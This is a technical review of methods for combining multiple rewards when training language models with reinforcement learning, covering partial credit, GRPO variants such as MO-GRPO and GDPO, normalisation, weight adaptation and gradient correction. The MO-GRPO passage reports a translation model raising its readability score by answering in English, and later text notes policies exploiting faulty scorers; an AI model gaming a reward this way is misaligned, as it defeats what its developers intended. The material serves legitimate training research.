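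### When all-or-nothing rewards help learning

Partial credit can trap a policy at a mediocre response. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy with one logit for each response. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward.

Suppose 1% of responses meet two constraints, 40% meet only the easier one and the rest meet neither. If we treat each kind as a single response and give half a point per constraint, the average reward is 0.21. The logit of the half-correct response then grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.116, and the logit of the fully correct response grows at 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079, almost 15 times slower. If we instead give a point only to fully correct responses, their logit grows at 0.0099 and the logit of the half-correct response falls.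 Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay learning the best response for an arbitrarily long time if that response is rare enough at the start.

They tested this by adding two formatting constraints to ordinary prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with group-relative advantages. When one constraint was noticeably easier at first, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with all-or-nothing rewards. When the constraints were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work. They also found cases where one constraint was much easier and the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with all-or-nothing rewards.

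All-or-nothing rewards fail when too few responses pass. A group of G samples gives a signal only if it contains both a pass and a failure, which happens with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G if each response passes with probability p. With groups of 8, that is 57% at p = 10% but 8% at p = 1%. When ProRubric put all criteria into a single set, every response received the same reward within about two-thirds of the sampled groups.

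Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, include a comparison of this kind. They trained small models to answer science questions correctly and in a required format, using either the sum or the product of the rewards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted was:

| Model | Before training | Sum | Product |
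|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.5% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0% | 6.3% | 9.6% |

Neither rule was better for both models. Before choosing, developers can sample responses from the current policy and measure how many meet all the criteria. If almost none do, they can start with partial credit and switch later.

### Rewards that cancel out

If two rewards are exact opposites, their average is zero for every response, so training has no signal. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this with a small model that writes numbers. One reward favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. Ordinary training on the average did not improve the model.

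Their method, ROSA, samples a set of n responses and gives each reward function R credit for its favourite:

maximise the average over R of E(max(R(y_1), …, R(y_n)))

With ROSA, the number-writing model learned to produce both kinds of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if each of m equally likely reward functions accepts exactly one response, different for each function, then for any n of at least 2 the best policy gives each of those responses with probability 1/m. In a test on maths problems, four rewards each required a correct answer in a different length range. The model trained on these rewards used all four ranges and was as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way, which mostly stayed within a narrower range.

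ROSA suits prompts for which different users want different answers, but it is a poor choice when one answer has to satisfy everyone. With helpfulness and safety as the two reward functions and n = 2, an even mixture of A and B scores 0.8, while always giving D scores 0.65. The mixture scores higher because half of the pairs contain both A and B, and ROSA doesn't require a single response to be both helpful and safe.

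### Merging separate policies

Developers can also train one policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. If they multiply the policies' probabilities, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_1(y | x)^α_1 · π_2(y | x)^α_2 · …

with exponents that add up to 1. This is very different from picking one of the policies at random for each prompt. Take two policies trained on helpfulness and safety with β = 0.1, from a reference policy that gives all four responses equally often. Picking one at random produces D about 3% of the time. Multiplying them with equal exponents produces D 39% of the time, because D is the response that both rate fairly highly.

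This follows from the exponential formula. Each policy is the reference policy times exp(r_k/β), so the product is the reference policy times exp(Σ α_k·r_k/β), which is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. With perfect training, any policy developers can get by merging this way, they can also get by training on a weighted sum. The advantages of merging are that training on one reward interferes less with training on another, and that developers can change the exponents without retraining.

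Liang and colleagues' method, PRISM, does this within one network by giving it a different learned prefix for each reward. PRISM also trains a negative policy on responses that fail at least one reward, and divides the combined probability by that policy's probability. It combines the policies token by token, which only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses.

For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on GPQA, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted was 28.4% with PRISM and 9.6% with the best alternative. Most of this gain came from formatting, since accuracy alone was 33.0% with PRISM and at most 30.8% with the alternatives. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the shares of correct and properly formatted answers were 28.6% and 27.5%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how badly the rewards interfere in ordinary training. PRISM also needs memory and computation for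 every policy, including the negative one, at each token.

A less compute-intensive option is to train a single preference-conditioned model, which takes the desired trade-off as an input. *Panacea* (2024) trained such models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using both weighted sums and Tchebycheff scalarisation, and they outperformed a method that merges separately trained models.

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* identifies two problems with these models on the same task: an optimisation gap, where conflicting gradients fragment behaviour across preferences, and a geometric gap, where weighted sums fail to recover non-convex regions of the trade-off. In its experiments, addressing only one gap was not enough. The set of average scores that unrestricted random policies could achieve is convex, so it can't be the source of the geometric gap. The more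 likely source is the limited set of policies that one network represents in practice, so a better combining rule may help even though a perfectly flexible policy wouldn't need it.

### Matching the rule to the requirement

| Rule | Requirement it suits | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Gains on one reward can make up for losses on another | Easy criteria make up for a critical one |
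| Tchebycheff | Average scores should be balanced | A reward with a wrong target dominates |
| Thresholds with multipliers | An average must reach a known minimum | The policy swings between extremes instead of mixing |
| Strict ranking | Nothing may outweigh a pass-or-fail requirement | Lower-ranked rewards never count if scores are continuous |
| Joint criteria | One response must meet several criteria at once | There is no signal if almost no response passes |
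| ROSA | Different users want different answers | Specialised answers beat one that suits everyone |
| Separate policies, merged | Users or developers choose the trade-off after training | Each extra policy adds computation |

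## Putting rewards on a common scale and setting weights

Many of these rules depend on weights. The nominal weights that developers choose can differ greatly from the effective weights, which are how strongly each reward influences training. They differ because the covariance law multiplies a reward's own weight by its variance among the sampled responses.

A reward's variance depends partly on its units. If the safety scorer in the cleaning-products example gives scores out of 10 instead of out of 1, B, the refusal, beats D by 10.2 to 7.6 with equal weights. Variance also depends on how often the policy earns the reward. If a share p of responses earn a pass-or-fail reward, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 1%. If two rewards with these pass rates are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the first step raises the easier one about 25 times as much as the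 harder one.

If developers divide each reward by its standard deviation, each reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation instead of its variance. The easier reward then rises about 5 times as much as the harder one, so normalising reduces the advantage of easy rewards but doesn't remove it.

### Rewards with more variance

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the most common algorithm that uses group-relative advantages. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward uncorrelated with the others has a correlation of σ_i/σ with the resulting advantage, where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method, also called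 MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

They tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, it learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. The same happened with Chinese. These are the shares of outputs that were not in Chinese, before and after they added a large penalty for such outputs to the readability reward:

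| Training | Original rewards | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

With the original rewards, a judge model preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's in 33.2% of cases, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, the rates were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO's better scaling made the faulty reward less harmful, but repairing the reward with the penalty removed most of the difference between the methods.

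Giving rewards equal influence can also stall training. In a test on general instructions, one reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both objectives matter, but training improved neither score much.

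### Normalising before or after adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that normalising the total can also erase the difference between earning one reward and earning several. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2), with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are the same. The update is therefore no larger when the second response is better on both rewards than when it is better on only one.

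Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward first:

A = Σ w_k·(r_k − group average of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

With weights of 1, the first case still gives (−0.71, 0.71), but the second gives (−1.41, 1.41). GDPO then normalises A across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. This step preserves the difference between the two cases because it divides every group's advantages by the same number.

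Removing the standard deviation from GRPO also distinguishes the two cases, giving advantages of (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). But GDPO also changes how rewards trade off within a group. Suppose only the first of four responses earns r_1, the second and third earn r_2, and the fourth earns nothing. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5, because their totals are equal. GDPO gives the first 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because fewer responses earned r_1 and its standard deviation is lower.

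Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can recover a signal when all the totals are equal. Their example has three responses with r_1 = (1, 1, 0) and r_2 = (0, 0, 1). But each reward is 1 minus the other, so with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call external tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the correctness of the call, and the other gave 1 point for the right format. These are the averages of five runs for the smaller model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

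| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% is probably due to the different scales of the rewards. When responses differ only in format, their totals differ by at most 1, while a difference in correctness can change the total by up to 6. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates from groups that differ only in format. Without this division, those updates may have been too small for the model to learn the format.

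For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. One reward gave a point for a correct answer and the other a point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the competition AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
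| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On AIME, GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, by up to 6.3 points of accuracy, but every model was less accurate than before training. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the differences in accuracy were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. With the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

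The third task was programming, with DeepSeek-R1-7B. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses broke the length limit less often.

### When changing a weight does nothing

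Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on the length reward for the 7B model so that it would prioritize correctness. Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by 0.2 points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time with a short response and 50% of the time with a long one. With a length weight of 1, the short response scores 1.2 on average and the long one 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the short response still scores higher, at 0.7. The long response scores higher only when the weight is below 0.3, the difference in accuracy. GDPO's normalisation changes the exact threshold, but the weight can still fall a long way without changing which response scores higher.

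The remedy is a conditioned reward, which pays for the easy objective only when the response has achieved the harder one. Here, a short response earned the length point only if its answer was correct. In the calculation, a short response then earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points even with a length weight of 1, so the long response wins with 0.5. The actual results for the 7B model on AIME, again with the share over the limit in brackets, were:

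| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Only for correct short responses | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

With GDPO and the conditioned reward, the model was more accurate than before training (55.4%), but it had many more length violations than with the ordinary length reward. The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 now steadily increased violations. However, a conditioned reward does not encourage brevity on problems that the model never solves.

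A reward can also depend on a condition other than correctness, such as length. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) give an image caption the reward for good writing only if its length is within a set range around a reference caption's. They chose this over a direct length penalty because a penalty could push the model towards the reference length before it had explored other captions.

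### Small differences that become large ones

The main objection to normalising each reward is that it enlarges trivial differences. Suppose four answers to a harmless question have safety scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, and only the fourth is helpful. The standard deviation of safety is 0.005, so the normalised safety scores are (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). The normalised helpfulness scores are (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5). With equal weights, the third and fourth answers tie, so a difference of 0.01 in safety counts as much as the difference between a helpful answer and an unhelpful one.

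If that difference is just noise in the scorer, training amplifies the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of noise, the lower bound on the error of the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the small constant added to the standard deviation stabilises a reward that barely varies. That works only if the standard deviation is small compared with the constant. A typical constant of 0.0001 makes almost no difference to a standard deviation of 0.005.

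Normalising the total has the same weakness when the main reward is constant. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for success and a small extra reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. If every attempt in a group fails, the success reward is constant. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the coefficient on the extra reward, provided this reward causes most of the remaining variation. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents succeeded at most 1% of the time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level without the extra reward.

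GDPO would partly avoid this problem, because it applies the weight after normalising. In a group where every attempt fails, a weight of 0.01 still keeps the extra reward's advantages small compared with the advantages in groups where some attempts succeed. But if every attempt in the batch fails, normalising across the batch cancels the weight again.

Removing the standard deviation helped Wang's agents but left Liu and colleagues' model unable to produce the required format. These results are compatible because the standard deviation enlarged a small reward in both cases, but the two rewards had different effects. Liu and colleagues' model needed to learn the format reward, while Wang's agents could raise the prediction reward without doing their task.

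There is also a general argument for dividing by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that this division gives larger steps on prompts where the objective curves less, and proves that these steps speed up learning under certain assumptions. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the benefit was strongest in the middle of training, and noisy gradients could reduce it early on.

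Developers can instead give each reward a fixed scale. Ichihara and colleagues measured the average and variance of both translation rewards on one dataset and used those values throughout training. This also prevented the exploitation they had seen with GRPO, and results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising every group. But fixed scales can fail if the data change, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that the statistics differed between text domains. Another option is to add a larger constant to each standard deviation. In the harmless-question example, adding 0.1 reduces the largest safety advantage from 1.5 to 0.07, but the largest helpfulness advantage only to 1.25.

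### Duplicates after normalisation

Normalising each reward puts duplicates on the same scale but still counts them separately. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still raise each other's covariance with the weighted sum. With weights of 1, two identical rewards each have a covariance of 2 with the sum, while a third, uncorrelated reward has a covariance of 1.

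Making one reward conditional on another can make the two nearly identical. If a model gets 67.5% of answers right, and 66.6% of all answers are both right and correctly formatted, a format reward given only for correct answers has a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy reward. Adding the format reward mostly increases the weight on accuracy.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for overlap by multiplying the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is now the rewards' correlation matrix. Shen and colleagues had used a similar transformation for rubrics, with equal weights. With unequal weights, the transformation can reverse a reward's effect. For two rewards with weights a > b, the lighter one gets a negative effective weight if their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run with those weights and a conditioned format reward, the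 average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Both format reward and accuracy rose under GDPO. Merging near-duplicate rewards before normalising is therefore safer.

### Tests by other groups

Three comparisons from 2026 suggest that GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less consistent than in the original tests:

| Test and measure | Model or number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
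|---|---|---|---|
| Olaleye and colleagues: tool calling, held-out accuracy score | 2 rewards | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| | 3 rewards | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| | 4 rewards | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Liang and colleagues: science questions, correct and properly formatted | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Hu and colleagues: programming with 7 rewards, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
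| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

In the tests by Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO raised the total training reward by about 7% with three rewards and 13% with four. With three rewards, held-out accuracy varied much more across the seven seeds for GRPO than for GDPO (a standard deviation of 7.6 points, compared with 1.2). GDPO may therefore help mainly by preventing bad runs. Liang and colleagues describe a version of GDPO that normalises the summed advantages within each group rather than across the batch. With two responses, this again gives the cases (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages, so their results may understate the benefit of the original method.

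*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also tested a revision that divides the total reward by a number based only on the correlations between rewards. The revision's average pass rate was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO's across all four sizes. Every response in a group has the same divisor, so this method changes how much each prompt counts but not how rewards trade off within a group.

Other results are more favourable to GDPO. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images, and Ye and colleagues found GDPO better than GRPO for captions. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on either faithfulness to the prompt or a preference score lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. However, in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on small budgets, Verma (2026) describes GDPO as an idea that failed, although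 this is one person's experience.

### Choosing the weights

Neither nominal weights nor normalisation guarantees the intended balance, so developers can use the covariance law to estimate the effect of candidate weights before training. In the cleaning-products example, if all four responses are equally likely, a small first step raises both rewards only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.98 and 1.05 times the weight on safety. Outside that range, one reward falls. The estimate holds only near the current policy, so developers still need to train with several widely spaced weights, such as 1, 0.25 and 0.06, and compare the results.

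Thresholds with multipliers depend less on the initial scale, because training finds the weight. If the safety score and its threshold are both 10 times as large, the right multiplier falls from 0.93 to 0.093. But the dual function's curvature becomes 100 times as large, so the old step size of 0.5 would overshoot badly. Developers have to divide it by 100 to get the same behaviour.

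## Watching the training run and correcting it

Because the covariances between rewards change along with the policy, developers have to keep checking the constraints during the run.

### What to log

The combined score can rise while one of its parts falls, so developers need more detailed records:

- the average of each reward, and how often it is the same for a whole group of responses
- the covariance of each reward with the training signal, meaning the advantages that the algorithm actually applies after normalising and clipping
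- every multiplier, along with the shortfall from its threshold
- the worst scores, such as the lowest 1%, as well as the averages
- a quality measure that plays no part in training, such as a stronger judge or occasional human ratings

The worst scores matter because thresholds apply only to averages, and the record of those scores needs to cover many batches. If one response in 1,000 is dangerous, about 60% of 512-response batches will contain no dangerous responses.

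| Problem | Typical pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two rewards stay almost perfectly correlated, and their multipliers drift while the sum stays stable |
| Conflict | One reward has a negative covariance with the training signal and falls while the combined score rises |
| Impossible thresholds | Multipliers keep rising while the averages level off below their thresholds |
| Gap | Every reward holds steady or improves, but the independent quality measure falls |
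| Unstable multiplier | The multiplier and its reward swing up and down, and the reward keeps crossing its threshold |

These patterns are only clues. Duplicate rewards can also produce a negative covariance, as the three brevity rewards did in the maths example, so developers should look for duplicates before concluding that two goals conflict. A falling quality measure can also mean the policy is exploiting a faulty scorer.

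### Falling rewards without gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang tested how often training improves some objectives at the expense of others, which they call cross-objective interference. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the mathematics dataset Math500. They used simple rules to score each response 0 or 1 on accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

They compared seven existing methods. Five combine the rewards: a fixed weighted sum, weights that change during training, Tchebycheff scalarisation, PAMA (a method designed for language models), and multipliers with thresholds of 0.9 on conciseness and clarity. The other two, GradNorm and MGDA, combine the gradients of the separate objectives.

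All seven methods caused interference on some models. With the Qwen2.5 base model, GradNorm quickly reduced accuracy in favour of conciseness and clarity, while the multipliers preserved accuracy but did little for the other two. With the instruction-tuned model, fixed and changing weights reduced accuracy, and PAMA did little for conciseness and clarity. Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under the same training procedures. The training algorithm also mattered. On the two Qwen2.5 models, Tchebycheff scalarisation kept accuracy fairly high with GRPO but collapsed with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

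Two objectives conflict, by the usual definition, if the cosine similarity of their gradients is negative. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines were mostly non-negative on all three models and approached zero during training. This is puzzling because if every cosine is non-negative, a small enough step along a weighted sum of the exact gradients can't lower any of the rewards.

One possible explanation is that the cosine weights responses differently from the covariance law. In the cleaning-products example, if a policy gives C and D 46% of the time each and A and B 4% each, helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.72. With one logit per response, the gradient of a reward with respect to a logit is p·(r − average r), where p is the response's probability and r is its reward. The dot product of two gradients therefore weights each response by p², while the covariance weights it by p.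 A and B, which cause the negative correlation, count for much less in the dot product, so the cosine is +0.19. If safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, a step under the covariance law lowers helpfulness, but a plain gradient step raises it. Real optimisers follow neither rule exactly, and noisy gradient estimates can also hide a conflict.

To explain why the models differed, Lu and Jiang use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

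½·‖∇V‖² ≥ μ·(V* − V)

Here V is the average combined score, V* is its highest possible value and μ is a positive constant. The condition means that the gradient can be small only when the score is nearly optimal, so training doesn't stall at a mediocre policy. The paper derives a formula for μ, whose value is larger if the model already gives the best response a high probability and if its parameters control its outputs evenly. This is a plausible reason for the differences, but the formula is of little use for long responses, because any particular long response has a tiny probability, which makes the formula's value for μ negative. Even a large μ guarantees only that the combined score improves, not that each reward does.

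### Adjusting the weights during the run

Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), raises the weight on any reward whose covariance with the training signal is too low. After each policy update, it does the following:

1. For each response, it averages the clipped advantage over the tokens. Tokens whose update the algorithm has clipped away count as zero.
2. For each reward, it computes the covariance with these averages among the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts to get c_m.
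3. It smooths the result with a moving average, c̄_m ← 0.9·c̄_m + 0.1·c_m.
4. It computes the deficit δ_m = max(0, c*_m − c̄_m), where the target c*_m is 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for conciseness and clarity.
5. It multiplies the reward's weight by exp(0.05·δ_m).

If the smoothed covariance for accuracy is 0.05, the deficit is 0.10 and the weight grows by 0.5% per update, or by 65% if the deficit lasts for 100 updates. The method adds almost no computation because training already produces the rewards and advantages.

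CTWA gave the most balanced results on all three models and the highest accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On the two Qwen2.5 models, multipliers had slightly higher accuracy after 500 steps but did worse on conciseness and clarity. The tests covered only small models and one dataset.

The method has several weaknesses. Developers must set the targets by hand, and the covariances predict only the next small step. The deficit is never negative, so a weight can rise but never fall. If two rewards are exact opposites, their covariances with the signal sum to zero, so at least one always misses a positive target and the weights never settle.

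A target can also become unreachable because training has succeeded. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, so their covariance with a pass-or-fail reward can't be much above √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The conciseness reward has a target of 0.08, and the limit drops below this once more than 99.4% of responses pass. CTWA then keeps raising the weight on conciseness although there is almost nothing left to improve. Developers can avoid this by freezing the weight of any reward that has reached a satisfactory level.

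### Correcting the gradients

Other methods compute a separate gradient for each reward and change how the gradients combine. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of two rewards are g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 1). Their dot product is negative (−2), so they conflict. A step along their sum, (−1, 1), lowers the first reward by 1 and raises the second by 3, in units of the step size.

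The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the direction (0.1, 0.3). A step in this direction raises both rewards by 0.1.

PCGrad, the method of *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

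g_1 ← g_1 − (g_1·g_2/‖g_2‖²)·g_2

and the same with the roles reversed. The two corrected gradients are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). A step along their sum raises the first reward by 0.2 and the second by 1.0.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that if MGDA's direction is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small change improves every reward to first order. The policy may still not be on the Pareto front. For example, with one logit per response, a policy that always gives C has zero gradients for both rewards, although D is better on both. PCGrad can also stop early. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that with two objectives, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much larger than the other.

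The same paper proves that PCGrad only rescales the gradients. In the example, PCGrad's direction equals 3·g_1 + 1.4·g_2, so summing the gradients with those weights would have produced the same step. Developers might be able to get the same benefit by choosing better weights.

Experiments on learning several tasks at once suggest that a weighted sum of the objectives, with suitable weights, can often match methods that resolve conflicts between gradients. The original paper on PCGrad, one such method, reported substantial gains in both supervised and reinforcement learning. But *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that weighted sums did as well as these methods on a variety of language and vision tasks, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes further comparisons with similar results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task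 and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the share of conflicting gradient pairs was a poor predictor of performance. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that methods for resolving conflicts can even reduce performance.

However, finding suitable weights can take many runs, and the 2022 comparison calls its own grid search computationally prohibitive. A correction that works in a single run could still save money.

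Some evidence suggests that corrections help language models. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted CAGrad to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. CAGrad searches within a set distance of the weighted gradient for the direction that most helps the objective with the smallest improvement. When the developers' weights were 0.8 and 0.2, this correction relied heavily on the less important objective, so Chen and colleagues capped each objective's coefficient in the correction at its original weight.

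They trained models to write summaries that were both good and short, using a dataset in which the better summary was the longer one in 60% of pairs. With unequal weights, a weighted loss generally improved the more important objective and worsened the other, while the capped method improved both. In safety tests with four models and three weightings, a judge that prioritised harmlessness preferred the capped method to the weighted loss in 10 of 12 comparisons. Some of these wins were narrow. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 83 prompts, which would give each win rate a standard error of about 5 points.

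In reinforcement learning, Lu and Jiang's results for MGDA and GradNorm are less encouraging. *GD²PO* (2026) points out that GDPO is also vulnerable to conflicts, because opposing advantages can still cancel out when it adds them.

### Removing redundant and conflicting constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with redundancy and conflict together. They call two constraints redundant if their gradients have a cosine of at least κ, and conflicting if the cosine is at most −σ. Their method, GradS, works as follows at each update:

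1. Put the constraints in random order and select the first.
2. Go through the others, and select each one that is neither redundant nor in conflict with any constraint already selected.
3. Choose one selected constraint at random, and multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by the selected share of all constraints.

If two of three constraints are copies of each other and the third is independent, GradS selects one copy and the independent constraint. Each is equally likely to determine the update, so the duplicated requirement no longer counts twice. If two constraints conflict, the random order determines which one can influence a given update.

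Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. In one task, a car earned reward for driving in a circle while staying inside a boundary and below a speed limit. These two constraints tend to be redundant, because fast cars leave the area more often. A harder version added a minimum speed, which can conflict with the speed limit. The table shows the reward and, in brackets, the cost of the most violated constraint as a multiple of its limit. The figures are averages over four training algorithms, each run with five seeds.

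| Constraint gradients used | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 142 (2.05) | 22 (2.94) |
| One at random | 221 (1.76) | 213 (1.46) |
| The most violated | 157 (1.01) | 5 (2.73) |
| GradS | 217 (1.11) | 197 (0.72) |

With two constraints, using every gradient often made the car too cautious. With the algorithm PPO, for example, the car's cost was 0.61 times the limit and its reward was 137, compared with 1.04 times the limit and 221 under GradS. The high average cost in the table comes from one unstable algorithm. With three constraints, the car learned little when training used all the gradients or only the gradient of the most violated constraint. Choosing one constraint at random earned slightly more reward than GradS but broke the limits. GradS still worked well when Yao and colleagues added more constraints with similar thresholds.

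Yao and colleagues' convergence proof bounds the average squared size of the constraint gradient. One term in the bound is proportional to the average number of constraints removed per update, and more training doesn't shrink it. They argue that this imprecision helps the policy escape poor solutions, but it also weakens the guarantee that the policy will satisfy every constraint. The method also needs a separate gradient for each constraint, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

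### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier accumulates past shortfalls, so it keeps rising while safety is below its threshold and is highest when safety reaches the threshold. The policy then overshoots. The multiplier starts to fall only once safety is above the threshold, and it may fall so far that safety drops below the threshold again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that such swings can grow. In the simplest version of their example, one update raises x·y by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y:

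x ← x + α·y and y ← y − α·x

The solution is x = y = 0, but each simultaneous update of x and y multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance is 12 times as large after 500 updates. The usual guarantee for multipliers covers only the average over all updates, but developers normally deploy the final policy.

An optimistic update replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), on the assumption that the most recent change will continue. Suppose safety has a threshold of 0.6 and rises from 0.55 to 0.59, so the shortfall drops from 0.05 to 0.01. An ordinary update raises the multiplier by 0.01α, but an optimistic one lowers it by 0.03α, because 2 × 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.03. If both updates in the x·y example are optimistic, the distance shrinks to about 8% of its original size after 500 updates.

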